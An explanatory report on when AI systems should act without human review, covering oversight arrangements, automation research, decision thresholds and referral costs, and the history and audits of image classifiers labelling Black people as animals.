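# Which tasks AI systems should not perform alone: non-verbal tasks, self-driving decisions and executive judgement

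## What it means for an AI system to act alone

An AI system acts alone when its output takes effect without a person examining that case first. For example, when a user uploads holiday pictures to a photo app, an image classifier (a system that assigns an image one or more labels from a set) sorts them under "beach", "dog" or "birthday", and nobody checks the labels before they appear. A wrong label on a picture of a cake does little harm, but software also acts alone when it brakes a car, moves a hospital scan down the queue or rejects a job application.

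Three kinds of task raise the question of when a person should take the lead, or at least be able to step in. The first is non-verbal tasks, whose input is images, sound, movement or physical surroundings rather than language. The second is driving, which also fits that definition but deserves separate treatment because the car moves among people at speed. The third is managing people or companies.

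Much software only advises. A judge who receives a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, for example, still has to pass sentence. A system makes a decision if its output takes effect unless somebody stops it. The same program can do either, depending on how an organisation uses it. A program that ranks job applicants only advises if a recruiter reads every application, but it effectively rejects the lowest-ranked applicants if nobody opens theirs.

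*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) tests a person's role in a decision by asking whether the output could appear without them. If it could not, the person is part of the decision. If it could, and the person can only prevent or change it, they oversee the decision from outside. Engineers usually call these positions "in the loop" and "on the loop", though they use both terms loosely. The practical difference shows when the person does nothing, because only a system with a person on the loop will still produce its output.

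### Four arrangements

Under prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person agrees. One example is a car that changes lanes only after its driver confirms. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the system does not act alone, but it adds a delay to every case, even when the system is right. Someone who must click "approve" several hundred times a day may also stop reading the requests, and the system is then effectively acting alone.

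Supervision means that a person watches the system act and can step in. The supervisor needs an override, which is a power to reject, reverse or stop what the system has decided or is doing. Baum and Laux give the example of an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and intervenes when something looks wrong. Much of the appeal is that one operator can cover many robots. Baum and Laux also argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than someone who must approve decisions in advance but does so without checking them. That is probably true, but it compares supervision done well with approval done badly, and a supervisor who has stopped paying attention will not step in when the system makes a mistake.

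A safe fallback is a state that a system can reach without human help when it cannot continue, such as a stopped car. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown for industrial processes that are simple and cheap to stop. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so a pilot or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a process can run on for several minutes without harm, a person may have time to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. An image classifier has no exact equivalent of a stopped car. The closest it can come is to give no label or to pass the case to a person, which is called referral.

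Review afterwards means that a person reconsiders a decision once it has taken effect, usually because someone has complained. This suits harm that a person can undo. An employer can still interview an applicant whom the software turned down, but no reviewer can reverse a collision. Review afterwards differs from a check beforehand in whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, as Baum and Laux point out, and not in the length of the delay. A bank that holds a day's automated loan refusals until an employee has gone through them has a check beforehand, because no letter has gone out. An auditor who reads the logs a week later can improve future decisions but does nothing for last week's customers.

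A single car can combine several of these arrangements. It may wait for the driver's consent before changing lanes, choose a route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency without waiting for consent.

That last function shows how a person can be present and have no control. The driver is awake, with both hands on the wheel, when the system detects an obstacle and brakes hard. The driver may see at once that the obstacle is a plastic bag, but the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it. People exercise any control they have over it earlier, when somebody sets the system's sensitivity and the distance at which it triggers.

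Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. The driver in the example understands this but cannot act in time. The clerk is able to refuse, but he no longer reads what he approves, so he doesn't know when he should. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The law increasingly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so organisations have a reason to appoint overseers whether or not they can prevent harm.

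Overseeing a task is also a different job from doing it with the system's help. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. The radiologist who reviews the flags and makes the diagnosis is doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who monitors the tool's performance for drift are overseeing it. One person can hold both roles, and sometimes nobody else is available. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this because a person who helps run a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it. They propose having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

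### Thresholds and errors

The head-scan tool gives each scan a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a system reports a match or acts on its output. With a threshold of 60%, a scan that scores 65% raises an alarm and one that scores 55% does not. A false positive is a match or alarm when there is nothing to find, such as a flag on a healthy brain. A false negative is a real match or hazard that the system misses, such as a bleed that scores 55%.

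Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose that 50 scans in 1,000 show bleeding. At a 60% threshold, the tool misses 10 of them (false negatives) and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy scans (false positives), so it is right 89.5% of the time. At 30%, it might miss only two bleeds but raise 285 false alarms, which would lower its accuracy to 71.3%. A tool that never raised an alarm would miss all 50 bleeds and still be 95% accurate. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a system may act alone, because that decision requires knowing which errors the system makes and whom they affect.

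Adding a person does not automatically cancel these errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Psychologists have tested this tendency, called automation bias, in experiments. A radiologist who sees no flag may miss a bleed that she would have found unaided. At the 60% threshold, the tool misses ten patients. If the radiologist misses one bleed in ten, independently of the tool's errors, she will catch about nine of those ten patients, but she will catch none if she takes the absence of a flag as proof of health.

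### How the three kinds of task differ

| Task | Time to step in | Can anyone learn the right answer later? | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, reading scans | Often hours or days; minutes in an emergency | Usually, if someone follows up | The person in the picture, or the patient |
| Driving | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | A crash is obvious; a near miss may leave no trace | People in the car and others on the road |
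| Managing people or companies | Hours to months | Often not | Applicants, employees, sometimes the whole firm |

In all three kinds of task, the people harmed often did not choose the system. A pedestrian has no say in what software an approaching car runs, and a job applicant may not know that software was involved. The systems also handle far more cases than anyone could examine closely, and when they are right most of the time, their few errors are scattered among many correct results.

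The possible safeguards depend on the task. Nobody can approve each movement of a steering wheel in advance, so driving has to rely on supervision or a safe fallback. A dismissal can nearly always wait for a manager to read the file, so lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping prior approval. Management decisions are harder to check afterwards. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, so it may never discover that it rejected a good one, and a company cannot rerun a year under another strategy. Scans and photographs are easier to check, provided that somebody goes back to look.

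### From Fitts's list to the ironies of automation

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, who were planning research for air traffic control, listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what those machines did better than people. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at acting quickly, applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly, deducing, computing, and doing many things at once. Designers have used the list ever since to divide work between people and machines.

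The group also concluded that people make poor monitors, a finding that does not fit well with much of what designers have done since. People grow bored and sometimes fall asleep during long stretches of inactivity, and they cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have followed the events leading up to it. The psychologists thought that machines should generally monitor people.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, describes ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to anyone. In a later version of the scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. If the person doesn't respond, the computer therefore does not act at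 level 5 but does at level 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents this as one more increment when the person's role has changed in kind.

Bainbridge observed that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including monitoring. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

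The operator's other task is to take over when something fails. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when the plant is behaving abnormally and needs more than ordinary skill. The operator also doesn't know enough about the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

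Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. She called this an impossible task. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, published the same year (1983), described the same kind of job, with very high responsibility and very little to do.

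Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about process plants and flight decks, based on other people's experiments, and it applies to some tasks better than others. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, so it fits a person watching a car drive itself along a motorway better than a radiologist who has a new scan to read every few minutes. The general problem has lasted, however. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though speed and reliability had improved.

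Fitts's group admitted that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and its list of human strengths is now a poor guide. AI systems in late 2026 recognise patterns in images and sound and infer general rules from examples. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Current systems may well be able to do tasks that those of a few years ago could not. Greater ability makes monitoring harder in one respect, because as errors become rarer, the monitor gets less practice at catching them and has less reason to trust her own judgement when she disagrees with the machine.

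## How to decide whether a task needs a person

Six questions cover most of what an organisation needs to know before it lets a system act alone. They work best in this order:

1. Can anyone undo the error?
2. Is there time for a person to step in?
3. Can anyone tell later whether the decision was right?
4. Do the errors fall on some groups more than others?
5. Does someone answerable owe the affected person a reason?
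6. Would a person do better?

The first question is whether an error can be undone, because a small, reversible mistake may only need review afterwards. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity. They would let AI systems run simple, low-risk tasks with little supervision because the mistakes are easy to correct. Dispensing medicines is also simple, but they want strict human oversight of it because a rare mistake can do great harm. Correcting an error may also not undo all the harm it caused. A claimant whose benefits stop by mistake may lose her flat before the money is repaid six months later.

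If nobody can undo an error, someone has to catch it before it does harm, and that takes time. Where there is no time, the designer needs a safe fallback or a reliable automatic response, as Bainbridge argued for industrial plants. Waiting can be as irreversible as acting. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) reports an example from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against letting it intercept incoming missiles, which requires a very fast response. He was unsure about a plane that seems to be on its way to bomb South Korea when there is no time to consult anyone. It is unclear how sure the system would have to be before it fired.

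The kind of evidence that can justify trusting a system depends on whether people can tell later if its decisions were right. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones. A bet on a horse has a clear standard because the horse either wins or doesn't. If a gambler keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. A professor's grades have a fuzzy standard, so people can only judge them by looking at the reasons for each one.

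Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics. Experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, so nobody could score its accuracy precisely, although experts in an early evaluation found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. MYCIN could also explain how it had reached a conclusion from its roughly 200 rules, so doctors could check its reasoning. Explanations from today's language models are weaker evidence, because a model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, and that justification may not describe how the model reached it.

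An organisation has to check separately how errors affect different groups because the people harmed can rarely see the pattern. Each knows about one wrong result, so only someone who has all the results and breaks them down by group can find out that most of the errors fall on a few people.

People may also be owed a reason for a decision, even when it is correct. Nobody needs a reason for a photo being filed under "beach", but a dismissed employee cannot contest the decision unless somebody can explain it and has the power to change it. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes a 1972 warning by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", which would leave no basis for challenging it.

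The comparison with a person comes last because judging which is better depends on the earlier answers about which errors matter, who suffers them, and whether anyone can count them. The comparison should be with the person who would actually do the job, perhaps late on a Friday with forty cases waiting, rather than with the best expert in the field.

People who disagree about automation often accept the same answers to these questions and differ over which one should settle the matter.

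### Reserving some decisions for people

Weizenbaum thought the decisive question was what a person is owed. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to a Social Science Research Council summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. On this view, a judge decides when working out the sentence that the guidelines prescribe, but chooses when asking whether the defendant deserves mercy.

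Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). He wrote that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he said he could set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but that its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs because it would learn about the world differently from a person. He opposed computer psychotherapy because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and he pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. His argument does not depend on computers being inaccurate, so their great gains in ability since 1976 do not refute it.

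Later writers have relied less on wisdom and more on dignity and accountability. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes conscience as making people take time over decisions with moral weight. A machine has no conscience to slow it down, and the people who run it can escape guilt by shifting moral responsibility to the program.

The best objections to Weizenbaum's argument came from his contemporaries. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) observed that the argument, taken to its extreme, would mean preferring the worst human decision-maker to the best possible program. He added that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so we are not necessarily safer because he has consulted it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought it premature to work on a computer psychotherapist. But in *Reply to Weizenbaum's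 Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked whether building one would be immoral if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as with any medical treatment. If such a program prevented suicides among people who would otherwise see no therapist, reserving the task for humans would lead to more deaths.

A defender can reply that a bad judge at least gives reasons under her own name, and that an appeal court can overrule her. This reply is reasonable, but it applies only to decisions for which somebody is actually accountable, and it covers fewer tasks than Weizenbaum had in mind. It probably covers sentencing a defendant or taking a child from its parents, but not reading a scan, because the patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. Impersonal treatment is sometimes even a virtue, as in Buchanan's example of voting, where we want the system to treat people as anonymous.

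### Giving the decision to whoever errs least

The opposing view treats the last question on the list, whether a person would do better, as decisive. Its classic text is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information about a case in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it in a fixed way. He collected some twenty studies that tested both on outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

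Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had similar results. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), who looked at mental health practitioners, found a 13% advantage for formulas in their most rigorous set of studies. These margins are modest, and in many studies the two methods were about equally accurate. But the formulas were often very simple and cost almost nothing to apply, so it is hard to justify using an expert who is only as accurate as a formula on grounds of accuracy alone.

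Moor put this position in philosophical terms when he argued that a computer's competence at a task is an empirical matter. He thought that for most kinds of decision nobody yet knew whether computers would match people, and that the way to find out was to look at the computers' record.

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain man will very probably go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Experts sometimes know decisive facts that the formula leaves out. The usual reply is that experts make too many exceptions. When researchers have let them overrule a formula, they have tended to do so too often and to be less accurate than if they had followed it every time.

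A more serious weakness of the accuracy test is that somebody has to be able to score the decisions. Meehl's studies used outcomes that researchers could look up. Under fuzzy standards there may be no such outcome. Even under clear standards, a doctor who sends more patients for tests may look less accurate than a formula only because she would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer. Defenders of the formula can correctly answer that human experts have no better record under fuzzy standards, but this leaves the choice between person and machine open.

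Moor also distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. A perfect record would show that a system has the ability, but someone would still have to give it the power, and Moor warned that delegating such power means delegating control.

### The person as a false safeguard

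Many organisations try to satisfy both camps by letting the system decide and having an employee sign off the result. *The Technology of Outrage* describes how people's work changes from making decisions with their own expertise to affirming what a program recommends. Critics say that the sign-off often protects nobody. They care most about whether the person has enough time, information and authority to step in and change the result. Ben Green, whose 2022 critique of oversight policies is the best-known statement of this view, argued that a nominal overseer can even make a flawed system look acceptable.

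The critics can cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Afroogh and colleagues summarise. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The likely reason is that the weaker partner cannot tell which of the stronger partner's answers to reject. The combinations did usually beat people working without AI, so the finding doesn't justify taking AI away from a doctor who uses it. The experiments also tested people working with AI rather than supervising it.

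Afroogh and colleagues, however, argue that involving a person may be worthwhile even when the AI is better on average, because people can help prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. For example, suppose a reviewer wrongly reverses ten good decisions at a cost of £50 each, but stops one error that would have cost £10,000. The reviewer has made the process less accurate but saved a net £9,500.

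The critics say an organisation should show that its reviewers catch such errors before it counts their review as a safeguard, which seems right. Buchanan drew a similar standard from Weizenbaum's book, where a competent manager must understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override it. If nobody in the job can meet that standard, responsibility belongs with the people who chose the system and set its threshold, since they had more control over the outcome than the employee who signed off on it.

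### When a system should refer a case

An organisation can split a task by letting the system decide the easy cases and refer the rest to a person. Engineers call this a reject option. C. K. Chow (1957), an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to correct readings, wrong readings and refusals to read. In 1970 he published a general account of the trade-off between errors and refusals, in which a system makes fewer errors as it refuses more cases.

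*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a task with two labels, "yes" and "no". If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between to a person. Probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to "yes", so the difference between them doesn't matter. If a referral is more than half as bad as an error, the system should never refer, because even a guess between two labels is right half the time.

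Chow's rule puts a single price on referral. But reviewers make mistakes too, and it helps to count those separately. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, q the chance that the case is still wrong after review, L the loss from an error and c the cost of the review. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it refers the case, the organisation pays c for the review and still faces an expected loss of q × L. Referral is therefore worthwhile when

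p × L > c + q × L

or, rearranged,

(p − q) × L > c.

The left-hand side is the expected loss that review prevents, and the right-hand side is the cost of review. Dividing both sides by L shows that a task should go to review when p is greater than the threshold q + c/L.

Suppose that reviewers leave 1% of cases wrong and that each review costs £20. If an error costs £10,000, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error (c/L) is 0.2%, so the system should refer any case in which its chance of being wrong is above 1.2%. If an error costs £50, c/L is 40% and the threshold rises to 41%. Review is therefore worth using on almost every doubtful case when an error costs £10,000, but on almost none when it costs £50.

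The value of q has to come from the cases the system would refer, which are likely to be harder than average. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. One is ambiguity, as when two conditions look alike on a scan. If the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart, more training data won't help, and a radiologist may do no better without another test. The other is novelty, when an input is unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor has broken or someone has altered the image to deceive the system. A person may do much better than the system on these cases, so q may be far below p.

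If automation bias leads reviewers to simply accept the system's answer, q equals p, the left-hand side is zero and no referral is worth its cost. The same is true when the review would arrive too late to change anything, as it would for most decisions in a moving car. A low threshold also sends more cases to the same reviewers, who then have less time for each. If that pushes q from 1% to 4%, the threshold for a £10,000 error rises from 1.2% to 4.2%, so an organisation has to set its threshold and its staffing together.

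### What the rule leaves out

The formula contains only one loss, L, so whoever sets L decides whose loss counts. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant may cost the employer £50 in extra recruiting and the applicant £10,000 in wages. The system refers cases above 41% if L is the employer's loss, and above 1.2% if L is the applicant's.

The formula cannot account for rights. If the system is wrong about one defendant in a thousand and human judges are wrong about one in a hundred, the formula would never send a case to a judge. Those error rates will not change the mind of someone who believes the defendant is owed a hearing. Some laws also give people a right to human involvement in certain decisions, whatever the reviews cost.

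If p, the system's chance of error, is an average, it can hide a higher error rate for some groups. Suppose a system reports a 1% chance of error for each of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The figure is correct on average, but the true chance is 0.5% for the majority and 5.5% for the minority. With a threshold of 1.2%, the system refers nobody. Yet if each error costs £10,000, spending £20 to review a minority member's case would prevent an expected loss of £450. Even with the true figures, the formula would recommend no referrals if reviewers left 6% of the minority's cases wrong, because q, the chance of error after review, would be higher than p. The group with the most errors would then get no review, and would need a better system or better reviewers.

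The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the system's chance of error. Chow assumed that the relevant probabilities were fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in practice they usually are not. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In the £10,000 example, a system that estimates its chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 5% will act alone, and each such case will cost an expected £380 more than a review.

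Misplaced confidence is especially dangerous with unfamiliar inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one remedy, a separate filter that compares each input with the training data and holds back anything too different, regardless of the system's confidence. The filter cannot catch mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data, so people also have to check a random sample of the cases that the system was confident enough to decide alone.

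## How image classifiers came to label Black people as animals

Google Photos, released as a separate app in May 2015, labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures on its own. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, noticed that the app had recognised his brother's graduation but had put pictures of Alciné and a friend at a concert, both of them Black, under "gorillas". In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Alciné traced the insult back to the days of slavery.

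Alciné complained on Twitter, where Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, apologised. Zunger said the team had removed the "gorilla" tag and would avoid potentially offensive tags in future, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*. Google resolved the complaint within 14 hours, but it reviewed the label only after Alciné, whom the label had insulted, reported it.

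The "gorilla" tag was still missing from Google Photos in 2018, when WIRED reporters loaded 40,000 images into the app for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" still worked.

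The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a smaller test of apps from four companies, using 44 images. Google Photos now failed on baboons and orangutans as well, so the block had apparently grown. Apple Photos recognised most animals, but the only primates it found were lemurs. Searching it for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon Photos responded to "gorilla" with a mixture of primates. Google said that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys did not outweigh the risk of harm, and Apple declined to comment.

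It is plausible but unclear that Google and Apple still block words for primates in late 2026, because the last direct evidence seems to be from 2023. The Museum of Failure's undated web page *Google PHOTOS* states that Google's block remains and that Apple copied it, but it reports no test. Google now has Ask Photos, a search tool built on its Gemini model. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) relays a complaint that the tool struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, which could be due to a block or just poor search. Google does seem to block other words. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user found in August that "cannabis" and "weed" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures.

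### Later cases at Google and Apple

Google also sells an image-labelling service, Google Vision. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes two experiments from April 2020. In the first, the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The second experiment is better evidence because it used a single picture, whereas two photographs can differ in many ways. The service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but changed it to "monocular" when the testers laid a salmon-coloured tint over the hand.

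This shows that colour affected the result for one picture, but not that the service makes such mistakes more often with dark skin. Google said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft who ran her own tests, also thought the service might simply have been inaccurate.

In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision on cartoon characters after a Berlin lawyer found pictures of Black people under "Animal" on his iPhone. In most cases, adding a dark overlay to a character's skin was enough for Google Vision to label it an animal instead of a human. The iPhone case is weaker evidence of racial bias because Apple's software had also labelled a white colleague's children "Animal".

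Such errors still occurred in 2025. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian woman who had lived past 100. He had edited the black-and-white picture to emphasise her dark skin against a white shirt. He reported no problem with the other pictures of her in his library. He found no way to correct the app, so the portrait would keep appearing unless he deleted it. Apple's apparent block on words for apes could not prevent this error because the label was "dog".

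### From pixels to a label

Outsiders cannot inspect the classifier inside Google Photos, but they can run CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text, and its users write their own labels. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, set out how models of this type classify a picture:

1. Software shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, trims it to a square and puts the brightness values on a standard scale.
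2. It inserts each label into a sentence, such as "a photo of a gorilla".
3. One neural network converts the picture into a list of 768 numbers, and another converts each sentence into a list of the same length. Training has adjusted the networks so that a picture and its own caption produce similar lists.
4. The software measures how similar the picture's list is to each sentence's list, and converts these similarities into shares that add up to 100%. The label with the largest share wins.

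The conversion in the last step uses a function called softmax. If s is the similarity between the picture and a label, then

share of a label = exp(100 × s) ÷ the sum of exp(100 × s) over all the labels.

Suppose a photograph of a man has a similarity of 0.23 with "gorilla", 0.22 with "human being" and 0.19 with "animal". The shares are then 72%, 27% and 1%, so a difference of 0.01 in similarity between "gorilla" and "human being" produces a nearly threefold difference in share.

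Now suppose the picture shows a teapot, which resembles none of the labels, and the similarities are 0.13, 0.12 and 0.09. The shares are again 72%, 27% and 1%, because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. A share of 72% therefore means that "gorilla" fits better than the other labels, though it may still fit badly. The shares have to add up to 100%, so some label always comes first, and the system will output it unless the designer has added a threshold or a way to refuse. Google Photos was an older system and may have scored its labels differently, but a high score on any fixed list may also go to a label that fits badly.

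### What produces the wrong scores

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training collection contained too few photographs of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. They were in a position to know both facts, but they inferred that the shortage of photographs caused the error. The inference is reasonable, but to confirm it, Google would have to retrain the same system on a collection with more photographs of Black people and see whether the error disappeared. Kayser-Bril lists other possible causes, including racist tagging by the people who labelled the training pictures, and concludes that nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit.

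A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training pictures could produce the error because a network learns whatever features separate the categories in those pictures. AlgorithmWatch mentions classifiers that labelled dogs as wolves when there was snow behind them. If nearly everyone in the pictures tagged "person" has light skin, the network treats light skin as evidence for "person". It then has less evidence that a dark-skinned face belongs to a person, and the face is similar in colour to the pictures tagged "gorilla".

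Exposure can make this worse. A camera usually sets one exposure for the whole scene, so a bright background or a white shirt can leave dark skin within a narrow range of low brightness values, with little contrast around the eyes and mouth. Shrinking the picture removes more detail. Damien suspected that his editing had caused the Apple software's error in this way. Poor light at the concert may also have contributed to Alciné's case, but that is a guess.

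The list of labels also matters. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) found that CLIP, a model built by OpenAI, where they worked, often gave young people animal or crime labels. When they added the label "child" and changed nothing else, the share of people aged 10 to 19 given an animal or crime label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Many of these pictures now had a better label available.

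The training objective may also contribute. A standard classifier learns by reducing an average penalty, which for each picture is −log(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the correct label. If that probability is 10%, the penalty is the same whether the system confused two breeds of dog or called a man a gorilla. Larger groups also affect the average more. If 2% of the pictures show Black people, a change that raises the penalty on those pictures by 0.4 still reduces the average if it lowers the penalty on all the others by 0.01. This can happen without anyone intending it, because every picture has the same weight.

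### What the audits measured

Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. The model had to choose among 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). It gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all faces and 14.4% of Black faces.

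A year later, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, repeated the test and got very different results.

| Group in FairFace | Non-human label, Agarwal and colleagues | Non-human label, Berg and colleagues | Crime label, Agarwal and colleagues | Crime label, Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 0.2% | 24.9% | 26.9% |
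| Indian | 7.6% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 2.7% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 0.1% | 19.7% | 8.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The fall from 14.4% to 0.2% may be due to the model's size, the wording of the labels or some other detail of the set-up, rather than to progress. Berg and colleagues tested a smaller version of CLIP, not a newer generation of model, and put each label into the phrase "a photo of a". They could not tell whether the OpenAI team had used such a phrase. Because a published error rate may not carry over, anyone deciding whether to deploy a classifier has reason to test the exact model and label list that will be in use.

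In both tests, CLIP gave crime labels to White faces more often than to Black faces, so an audit of crime labels alone would have missed the problem with animal labels.

Birhane and colleagues tested whether more training data would help. They compared two models with the same design, one trained on 400 million pictures from LAION, a public collection taken from the web, and the other on about 2 billion. The models had to label pictures of 597 people, all in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions against a white background, as either "human being" or one of the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test. With the larger collection, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% to 77.4%, and the share of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%.

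These percentages depend heavily on the list, which contained only one harmless label. Even the model trained on less data gave 81% of all the faces an offensive label. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", and an unsmiling face against a plain wall may resemble a police photograph. The increase between the models is more informative than either percentage alone, because both models were given the same list. However, the collections also differed in quality. LAION had relaxed its filter for the larger one, and a language model flagged 0.34% of its captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive, against 0.30% for the smaller one. In a 2024 follow-up, Birhane's group found that larger models labelled Black men "criminal" more often when trained on the larger collection, while smaller models did so less often.

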